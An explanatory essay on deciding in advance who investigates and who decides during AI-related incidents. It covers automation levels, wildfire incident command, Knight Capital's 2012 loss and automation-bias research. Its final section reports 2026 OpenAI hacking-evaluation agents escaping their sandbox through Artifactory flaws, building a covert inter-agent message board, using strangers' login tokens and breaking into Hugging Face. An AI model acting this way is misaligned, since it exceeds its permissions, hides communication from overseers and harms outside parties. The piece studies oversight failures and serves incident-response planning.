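# Deciding before a crisis what AI may investigate and what humans must decide

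## What has to be settled before an emergency

When a computer system starts to do harm, responding involves two jobs, finding out what is happening and deciding what to do about it. AI tools can do much of the investigation by reading logs, putting events in order and suggesting causes. An organisation may still want named people to decide whether to stop a service, whom to warn and when to restart. Arrangements made before a crisis divide these jobs while there is still time to argue about who should do what.

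In a hypothetical case, a company runs a system that automatically collects prices from other firms' websites. At 3 a.m. an AI monitoring tool reports that the system is probably attacking one of those firms, because it is trying thousands of passwords on a login page. The only employee awake is a junior engineer. She has the credentials to switch the system off, but nobody has told her whether she may. The tool has reported only a probable attack, customers in other time zones rely on the service, and her manager isn't answering the phone.

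She lacks a decision right, which is the recognised authority of a named role to make a particular choice. "Recognised" means that her manager has to accept the choice in the morning, even if it turns out to have been a mistake. The right belongs to a role, such as the engineer on night duty, because any particular person may be asleep, on leave or gone from the company.

### Four activities, and who does each

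*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work shared by people and machines into four activities: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the 3 a.m. case, the tool collects information when it pulls the connection records, and analyses it when it classifies the pattern as likely password guessing. Somebody then has to choose whether to switch the system off, and a person or a machine has to cut the connection.

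A designer can automate each activity to a different degree. The paper builds on an older ten-point scale, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. Two neighbouring points in the middle matter most for emergencies. At one, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if a human approves. At the next, the computer gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. If the action is shutting down a system and the human is asleep, the system keeps running under the first arrangement but shuts down under the second. A company could truthfully describe either arrangement as having "a human in the loop".

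The phrase is just as vague about what the human does. She might gather the records and feed them to the tool, check its reasoning, make the choice, or merely press a button to carry out a choice that the software has in effect already made. Pressing the button is the weakest safeguard of these, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can also make sense for a person to make the choice and software to carry it out. For example, she might decide to lock out every compromised account and have software do it in seconds, when doing it herself would take all night.

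The four-part scheme is a poor guide to how well the engineer will perform, but it works well for checking that somebody has assigned all four jobs. In a published exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a fellow researcher in the field, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that the models' predictions often fail to match real life. The scheme also assumes one operator and one machine, whereas an emergency involves several people and several tools.

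### Why looking is not harmless

Investigation here means collecting and analysing information to find out what happened and what is still happening, without changing the systems affected. An organisation can't safely hand all of this to an AI tool and worry only about how to respond, because an investigation can itself do damage.

Privacy is the clearest example of what has to be settled in advance. The records that reveal an attack may also contain customers' messages, addresses and passwords, and an AI tool with access to everything may copy them to an outside supplier's servers. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Intelligence/Investigations Function Guidance and Field Operations Guide* (2013) sets limits on investigations even during a disaster. It tells investigators to protect privacy and civil rights and to share information only with people who have the clearance, the access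 and the need to know.

Evidence is also fragile. FEMA warns that uncoordinated investigators can create conflicting records, analyse the same digital evidence by different methods and follow different procedures for documenting who held the evidence and when (the chain of custody). The risk is easy to underrate on a computer, where even routine actions can destroy evidence. Opening a file can alter the record of its last use, and restarting a machine wipes its working memory. An intruder who is still inside the system may also notice the investigator's login, then delete traces or speed up the attack.

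The subtlest harm is that the person who has to choose may see only the options that the investigation has not ruled out. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes how this happens in groups of people and AI systems, where whoever first reaches a confident conclusion draws the others towards it, whether or not the evidence justifies the confidence. Pareschi proposes giving the decider several competing explanations, weighted by plausibility, and the evidence that would distinguish them.

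Pareschi's method uses a number called κ, between −1 and 1, to express whether two hypotheses strengthen or weaken each other. An explanation that scores above a threshold called τ is believed and fit to act on, while one with a positive score below τ is only suspected and stays open. A language model proposes the explanations, experts adjust the interactions, and the institution sets τ according to the stakes. Pareschi works through examples of an epidemic and a cyberattack, which show that the method can run but are weak evidence that crisis teams would decide better with it. He concedes that the method assumes a catalogue that already contains the relevant causes, so it would miss a new kind of failure.

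The basic idea works without the formal apparatus. In the 3 a.m. example, an intruder may have taken over the company's system, a software fault may be making it repeat a failed login endlessly, or the other firm may have hired the company to test its defences, and only the day staff know. A quick look at the contracts would show whether it is a test. If it isn't, the engineer can cut the connection without knowing which of the other two explanations is true, though the company will need to know before it restores the service.

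How sure she has to be depends on the action. Suppose an hour's outage costs the company $10,000, and an hour of real attack does $200,000 of damage to the other firm, all of which a stop would prevent. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, stopping is worth it when *p* × 200,000 is greater than 10,000, that is, when *p* is above 5%. "Probably" is well above that threshold. Naming a culprit in public should require a far higher probability, because a false accusation is hard to take back.

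The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on counting a dollar of the other firm's loss the same as a dollar of the employer's. The engineer should not make that judgement alone. Someone senior has to settle it, preferably before an emergency.

### What wildfire crews worked out

Fire services faced the question of who may decide what long before it arose for AI. In 1970, wildfires burned more than half a million acres of California in 13 days, killing 16 people and destroying 700 structures, according to *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline from FIRESCOPE, the joint programme that fire agencies set up afterwards. O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)*, a book chapter on the same history, gives 13 deaths. The crews knew how to fight fires but, according to O'Reilly's chapter, lacked a common framework for managing a fire together and a standard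 approach to leadership.

The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists what went wrong in those years: too many people reporting to one supervisor, incompatible radios, different words for the same things, unreliable information, and unclear lines of authority. According to the document, the worst problem was probably that nobody had clearly stated what the response was meant to achieve.

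The Incident Command System, created to help agencies work together in emergencies, took years to put in place. Congress paid for the research in 1971, but the agencies didn't agree on common terms and procedures until 1976, and the Los Angeles Fire Department formally adopted the system in 1978. The five years it took to reach that agreement suggest that such things would be hard to settle during an emergency.

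One person, the incident commander, directs the response while the emergency lasts, whatever their usual rank. Agencies choose the commander by qualifications and experience. The commander sets objectives and strategy, approves the plan and authorises information released to the public. When several agencies share responsibility, their representatives can command jointly. Everybody else has exactly one supervisor. Deputies must have the same qualifications as the person they stand in for and be ready to take over at any time, which rules out the common practice of naming whoever is available.

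Two other rules are directly relevant to AI. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) lets the commander appoint technical specialists as advisers with no authority to direct anything. The rule concerns people, but an AI investigator could sensibly hold the same position, close to the commander and free to report but unable to give orders. The second rule makes investigation a separate function that the commander can place wherever it fits. It runs alongside the rescue work, and saving lives takes priority over finding the cause.

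The system also lets the safety officer, not just the commander, stop an unsafe act on the spot. A company could similarly let its night engineer stop a system but require someone with more authority to decide when to restart it. This split makes sense where a mistaken stop would do little harm compared with a mistaken restart. It makes much less sense for a hospital's patient records, where losing access could itself endanger patients.

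These accounts come largely from the agencies that built or teach the system, and the wide adoption they describe is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in results would be. Fire crews also use the system for routine incidents, so they have had practice when a big fire comes. A company that opens its emergency plan once a year learns the terms without getting that practice. Human attackers can also forge evidence, which fires do not do.

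### Delegations, plans and binding rules

The engineer would have less difficulty if her company had delegated authority to her. Delegation gives someone the power to choose without prescribing the choice. FEMA's *Delegation of Authority*, a training page, defines it as granting authority to carry out specific functions, ideally in writing. FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview* adds that such a document should include legal and financial limits, reporting requirements and the organisation's priorities. People don't need a delegation for acts that already fall within their job, so a fire chief can probably take command at a burning building without one. FEMA tells course participants who are unsure where their own authority ends to clear it up with their agency, and the engineer should have done the same with her company before the emergency.

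A plan states an intention, such as "if one of our systems attacks an outsider, we will shut it down." The people who wrote it can drop it if the shutdown looks expensive. A pre-commitment fixes the rule or choice in advance so that it holds when there is pressure to depart from it. The same sentence becomes a pre-commitment once something makes it binding, such as software that cuts the connection automatically, or a rule that only two directors acting together can keep the system running. This also makes it harder to depart from the rule for a good reason that nobody foresaw, so it makes sense to bind only the choices where the organisation expects pressure to distort its judgement.

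A pre-commitment must state in advance an observable condition, called a trigger, and the response it requires. "More than 500 failed logins in ten minutes against an address we do not own" is a usable trigger because an engineer can check it herself. "A serious attack" is too vague, since people will argue during the emergency about what counts as serious.

The plan also needs a default action that happens automatically if no authorised person answers within a set time. Under the Incident Command System, any job the commander has not delegated stays with the commander, and the same rule applies at each level below. This establishes who is responsible, but not what happens if that person is asleep. If an organisation writes no default action, the default is that the system continues whatever it was doing.

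However, anyone who can fake the trigger for an automatic shutdown can shut the service down. More broadly, Pareschi points out that an adversary may stage misleading behaviour to provoke a hasty conclusion. These risks are a reason to choose defaults that are limited and easy to reverse. For example, disconnecting a machine from the internet but leaving it switched on limits the harm and preserves the contents of its memory for investigators, whereas wiping it does neither well.

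Put together, an arrangement has to answer eight questions.

| Matter | Question to answer beforehand | At 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which people and which AI tools may read which data? | May the tool open customers' messages, or only connection records? |
| Triggers | Which observable conditions require which response? | How many failed logins are enough? |
| Decision rights | Which role may stop the system, warn outsiders or restart? | May the night engineer cut the connection alone? |
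| Deputies | Who takes over if the first person does not answer, and with what authority? | Whom does she ring after the voicemail? |
| Reporting line | Who reports to whom, and whose instructions count? | Does she answer to her manager or to an incident commander? |
| Default action | What happens if nobody answers, and after how long? | Does the system run on, or lose its connection after ten minutes? |
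| Record | Who writes down what the tool reported, what people chose and why? | Will anyone be able to reconstruct what she knew? |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the outcome, including the outcome of a default? | Who faces the customers if it was a false alarm? |

Organisations are most tempted to leave the last row blank. The Incident Command System does not allow this. A delegation of authority lets the incident commander take charge, but the official who granted it keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident. Under the same rule, the company's engineer could order the shutdown on her own authority, but her directors would still be accountable for giving her that authority, for the threshold they chose and for whatever the software did while everyone was asleep.

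## Why people improvise badly when time is short

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made trades that nobody had requested. The firm lost more than $460 million. The system was not AI, but Knight's staff were in much the same position as the engineer at 3 a.m. They could see that something was going badly wrong, but they didn't know why, and nobody had told them when to disconnect the system.

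The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still carried an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers when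 installing it. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The first warnings were e-mails that an internal system began sending staff at 8:01 a.m. There were 97 of them, and they mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong. An AI tool might well have picked them out, since software is good at finding a repeated error among routine messages, but a person would still have had to decide what to do about it.

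When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth, Power Peg started without its counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

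Senior staff saw positions building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions had come from.

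The technology team then tried to find and fix the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common first response when a new release causes problems, and it would have been a reasonable guess here. But the previous version contained Power Peg, so customer orders reaching those seven servers now set off the same fault and made the problem worse.

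Knight's team tried to repair SMARS before disconnecting it from the market, although only the repair required them to understand the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. The agency concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

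This is good evidence that the guidance was missing, but weaker evidence that guidance alone would have saved the firm. The order does not record what anyone in the room believed they were allowed to do. A lack of rank was probably not the obstacle, because senior people were already watching. The SEC also pointed to simpler remedies. A second technician checking the installation or a procedure for reading the e-mails could have prevented the whole episode.

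### What the market-access rule required

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, which the SEC had adopted less than two years earlier, in November 2010, for brokers and dealers with access to the exchanges. According to the order, the rule requires a firm to keep written risk controls and supervisory procedures. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that are plainly erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

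Here, the capital limit is a trigger and blocking the order is a default action. The rule requires both because the damage can spread to other people. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The rule has less to do with decision rights. None of the requirements listed in the order makes a firm name the person who may shut the system down. The SEC addressed that question after the loss, through the general duty to have adequate supervisory procedures.

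Before the rule's deadline, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, largely by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the written review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. The chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was not what the rule required. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had no such protection.

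Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was under 3% of what the firm lost in the market, so it can hardly have been a broker's main reason to take such controls seriously.

### What threat does to groups

Knight is a single case, and a well-prepared firm might also have done badly that morning. Researchers have asked whether people in general make worse decisions under threat.

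Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed the best-known answer in organisational research, the threat-rigidity effect. When something threatens the vital interests of a person, a group or an organisation, people tend to take in less information, through fewer channels, and control tends to pass to fewer people, usually those higher up. Both changes push the group towards the response it already knows best.

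If the theory is right, the engineer's superiors will take the decision away from her at 3 a.m. just when they are taking in less of what she could tell them, even though she is the person closest to the evidence. Giving her role a written right to decide would work against that tendency. But a line in a plan would not be enough, because the managers who take the decision back could also change the plan.

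According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, a group closes ranks only when it blames an outside threat and expects to win. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and control loosens. An AI company whose own system has attacked someone could easily be in the second position. Staw and his co-authors also did not claim that rigidity is always harmful. If the emergency resembles earlier ones, a familiar response may be exactly right.

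The support for all this is uneven. The three authors collected no new data, and much of their evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the subsequent research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. Some newer support comes from small groups. In the three studies reported in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental*, group members who experienced a disagreement as a threat held their first opinions more rigidly and processed information with more bias than members who experienced it as a challenge.

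In a laboratory experiment with 101 undergraduates, students under stress were more likely than unstressed students to answer decision problems on a computer before they had looked at all the alternatives. They also looked through the alternatives less systematically. Some of the stressed students could control the stressor and others could not, but this made no difference. The way students scanned the alternatives also correlated with whether they got the right answer.

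The students stopped looking early even though they had no time limit. An organisation that gives its staff an extra ten minutes may therefore not get ten more minutes of thought. A short list of options, written before a crisis, would at least show them the ones they had overlooked. This is an inference from students solving puzzles, and an engineer who does this work every week may behave differently.

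### Events missed and wrong advice followed

On average, a machine that monitors the system and suggests what to do often helps people under stress, but problems arise when it gives a wrong suggestion or none at all.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computerised aid. In what appears to be the same experiment, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

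The aid did not announce six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each mistake.

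Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, against 84% for those working alone. A company that judged such a tool by its average results would keep it, which would be right for routine work. But emergencies are likely to contain more of the events that a tool was not built to notice, and the students with the aid did far worse than the others on events it did not announce.

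The errors were more common among students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. Their questionnaire answers don't quite fit the explanation that they trusted the aid too much, since on average they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. So telling staff that an AI tool is fallible may not be enough. They also need to know which checks remain theirs.

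Trained pilots did no better in a related simulation described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet the pilots knew the right rule. They wrote afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

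*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias that need different remedies. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at easily available evidence. In the strong form, the person sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Requiring the engineer to open the connection records before she acts could cure the weak form, but it would not help if she reads them and still assumes that the tool must be right.

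They also suggest that an error may not count as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it, which affects who should be held responsible. If a company has one engineer check 400 AI findings in an hour, the company is mostly at fault for any wrong ones she accepts.

Earlier research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that automation bias tends to increase when a machine recommends a specific action, compared with when it only helps with the analysis. This finding supports separating investigation from decision. On this evidence, an AI investigator that reports "thousands of failed logins, three possible causes" would leave more room for judgement than one that reports "shut down now". But the response would be slower, and the advice to shut down may be correct. They also note that people can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting good advice from a machine because they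 have seen it make mistakes.

### Language models and the clock

These experiments used aids much simpler than a modern language model. A model can read every document in a case and explain its reasoning fluently, which might make people check more or check less. There is little direct evidence on how people use one when they are short of time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) surveyed earlier experiments that had varied time constraints and identified none that had given people a language model and too little time for the task.

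They ran one themselves, with 393 participants. Each played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and had to write an essay justifying their decision. Half had 10 minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be too short, and the others had 30. Within each group, some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) the whole time, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how far to trust them, and lost points for errors such as fabrication.

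With only 10 minutes, the chatbot helped people who had it from the start. People with early access scored an average of 3.80 and those with continuous access 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people who worked alone. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people who began on their own tended to write better essays. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

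This counts against the simple claim that people in a hurry should avoid AI. When people have no time to read the evidence, a quick machine summary may well be better than nothing. But the conditions favoured the chatbot. It had all the documents, and the researchers never saw it misrepresent one in their tests, whereas the aid in the flight simulator was sometimes wrong. The score also measured how well people argued for their decision, not whether the decision was right.

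The reversal still suggests letting the AI go first when deciding whether to stop a system, since that is a decision for the first ten minutes. Restarting the system can usually wait, so the people who decide on it could read the main evidence themselves before they see the AI's account. They would still have reason to consult the AI at that stage, because in the 30-minute group, people who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided arguments than people who never had it.

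Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested specialists with an image-analysis tool (not a language model) that was sometimes wrong. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown to them. They judged half of the images under time pressure.

The AI improved their estimates on average. In about 7% of cases, however, a specialist who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the specialists lean harder on the machine. Researchers often measure such reliance as

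weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 52%, the weight given to the AI's answer is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its answer. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives a similar reliance score for cases in which the AI misled a specialist. The score was 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it, but there were only 38 such cases, so the difference is suggestive at best. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

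More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. This is somewhat reassuring for companies that can put experienced people on call at night, but many companies give the night shift to their newest staff.

### The argument for settling authority early

The argument for settling authority before an emergency rests on four premises:

1. Establishing who has authority takes time.
2. The people responding have only part of the information.
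3. Their incentives favour carrying on.
4. The machine acts faster than anyone can call a meeting.

If all four premises hold, an organisation that waits for an emergency to decide who may stop the system will tend to decide late, with too little information, and in favour of keeping it running. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

The time it takes to establish authority is most obvious when several organisations are involved. California's fire agencies needed five years to agree on common terms and procedures. Inside one firm with its managers in the room, establishing authority may take seconds. The delay matters most at night, at weekends and wherever the harm crosses a boundary between departments or companies.

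People almost always decide with partial information, and an AI investigator helps more with some kinds of uncertainty than with others. *Coping with Uncertainty*, an analysis of 102 people's accounts of deciding under uncertainty, distinguishes incomplete information, inadequate understanding, and alternatives the decider can't choose between. AI can help a great deal with missing information because it can search quickly, and it may also help people understand what they are seeing. But if the engineer knows the facts and still can't choose between harming her employer's customers and harming a stranger's business, more searching won't settle it.

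The claim about incentives is plausible but has the least direct evidence here. Someone who stops a service causes a visible loss that others can trace to them, while someone who waits usually shares the blame with colleagues and may turn out to have been right. In the 3 a.m. case, the engineer would have to explain a $10,000 outage to her manager, while the $200,000 of damage would fall on another firm. However, the SEC order does not establish that anyone at Knight kept SMARS running to protect revenue. The staff may have believed they were about to fix it. Some jobs have the opposite incentive. A security analyst whose managers punish missed attacks but never false alarms will shut down too much.

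Machine speed is the easiest premise to quantify. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of unwanted trading. At that rate, a five-minute conference call would have cost $50 million. Many systems do harm far more slowly. If a chatbot has been giving poor financial advice for a month, meeting this afternoon to decide what to do is probably fine.

The four premises, if true, imply that choices made during an emergency are likely to be poor. But choices made beforehand may be no better, because the people who make them don't know what the emergency will be.

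### The case for improvising

People who defend improvisation have good evidence that some people decide very well under time pressure. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studied fire commanders, who had to choose within seconds or minutes while a building burned. By their own account, they seldom compared options. An experienced commander would recognise the fire as a familiar type, think of a response that had worked on such fires, check it mentally for problems and, if he found none, give the order. He considered a second option only if he found a problem with the first.

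This undermines the usual reading of the experiments on stress. The stressed students looked bad partly because they failed to examine every alternative, but a good commander doesn't do that either. In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), a collection on how people decide in real settings, Beach and Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions. On this view, making the commander list and rank his options would slow him down and might well lead to a worse choice.

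Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, analysed the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, in which a Montana wildfire overran a crew of firefighters and killed 13 of them. As the flames closed in, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a fire in the grass ahead of him and survived by lying down in the ashes, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. Neither procedure nor training had taught him to do this. Weick thought organisations should cultivate the ability to improvise, because sooner or later they will meet a situation that their routines do not fit.

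Knight's own history supports the complaint that plans fit the last crisis. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding a line about test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. A thicker emergency manual written on the same principle would have covered test data thoroughly without mentioning Power Peg.

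The research on threat can also support this side. If people under threat fall back on the response they know best, people drilled in a detailed plan will fall back on that plan even when it doesn't fit. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that large and unusual emergencies call for flexibility and creativity, which are hard to achieve under threat. It suggests borrowing from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and challenge one another, and from organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents.

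### Fixing authority without fixing every action

Most of this evidence counts against scripts, but much less of it counts against deciding beforehand who is in charge. Klein's commanders improvised their tactics, and they could act within seconds partly because everyone at the fire already accepted their orders.

Mann Gulch is a harsher example. Dodge, the foreman, called to his men to join him in the burned patch, but none of them did. They had not trained together as a crew, his idea looked insane, and the group was falling apart by then. Weick put great weight on this collapse of roles. Dodge's improvisation was brilliant, but it saved only him. His formal authority was not enough, because the men also needed reason to trust him, which comes from working together beforehand.

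In later work with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his research on errors of judgement, Klein agreed that quick intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had practice with good feedback. Fire commanders see many fires, but an engineer may never have seen an AI system attack another company, and what she learned from last year's model may not apply to this year's. Even people with experience and recognised authority can decide badly, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner.

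Fixing authority in advance can be a mistake if it leaves the decision with someone who understands the problem less well than a more junior colleague. A sensible arrangement therefore needs a quick way to hand the decision over and record the handover. For example, the incident commander could pass a technical choice to the engineer who knows the system.

Some actions also have to be fixed in advance because no person, however well authorised, can act in time, as when a system is making 1,500 trades a second. Knight needed software that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it and cut the connection when the two stopped matching. Nobody would have had to predict Power Peg, because the rule would have worked for any fault that made the system send far more orders than customers had placed. The complaint about fighting the last crisis therefore applies much less to this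 rule than to a checklist item.

The more an action depends on the cause of the trouble, the harder it is to decide on in advance. Disconnecting SMARS required almost no understanding of what had gone wrong, but removing the new code required a correct diagnosis. Knight could have let any engineer on the desk disconnect the system, required a senior manager's approval to reconnect it, and left the repair to whoever understood the software. For engineers to use the authority to disconnect, Knight would also have had to accept that some false alarms would leave customers' orders unfilled, and not punish anyone who raised one in good faith.

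## OpenAI in 2026: early warnings and the decision to stop

Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to disconnect a system they did not understand, whereas OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had nearly eight weeks to act on warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that can run programs and work through a long task by itself.) OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July. The work continued after the first two and stopped for about two days after the third.

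The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Parts of it are unflattering to the company, and those parts are the most believable. The report times many of the agents' actions to the minute. It is much vaguer about the staff, using phrases such as "an internal team", and it does not establish who had the right to stop the work at any stage.

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran so that the agents could install software without direct internet access. They also used Artifactory to leave one another messages, although OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone. Staff came across this improvised message board twice before the leaders of incident response knew what it was.

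### A warning in late May

An agent in a training run posted the first message on 12 May, asking others to upload a file it could not find. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found forbidden internet access.

So one team knew, but OpenAI has not said which one, whom it told or whether it could have halted a training run. When the leaders responsible for incident response faced a related emergency 40 days later, the message board was still "not apparent" to them, in OpenAI's words. That could mean that nobody had told them, or that they had been told but didn't understand why it mattered.

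Stopping in May would have done more good than it seemed, because the models were still in training, and training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a good score. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the hacking. The agents that built a new message board in July had gone through training while the first one was up, so the delay probably produced a model more inclined to repeat this behaviour.

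On 26 May, in unrelated research, agents also used six login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed online, and created a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. But an agent's use of a stranger's credentials would have been reasonable grounds for calling someone senior.

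### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

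This decision looks the worst in hindsight, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. One plausible reason is that people expect port sweeps in a hacking test, so once the responders had traced the alarm to ExploitGym, they may have felt that they had solved the problem. But they still needed to ask whether agents in that test should have been able to do such things.

OpenAI also doesn't say whose decision it was. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, but perhaps nobody made a choice and the run continued by default. What the responders knew about the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it a week later. The evaluation went on, and by 29 June the agents were running their own commands on Artifactory through add-on programs they had installed.

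### Outage, repair and restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders to an alert on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that an intruder controlled the program. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July they had a rebuilt version online, with the known route to administrator access closed. OpenAI told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about the flaw the same day.

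Responders shut down a shared service within hours, so nobody seems to have lacked the authority to act at this point. But the leaders did not know about the message board or what it implied, so they dealt with a compromised server and did not address why the models kept doing this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, adds that the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. This removed the clearest sign of the wider problem before the leaders had recognised it.

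OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. It has not disclosed who made this restoration decision or what evidence they required first. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the repair and at most about one day after the evaluations resumed. By 16:01 they had a new message board.

Someone who had to sign off the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing on Artifactory and whether they would try it again. That person could have found much of the answer in the preserved storage or by asking two groups of colleagues. But they would have needed to know to ask, and the repair probably looked complete. Logs from 6 July show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt program.

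### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI lists no alert of its own from those days. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not connected it to these evaluations. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

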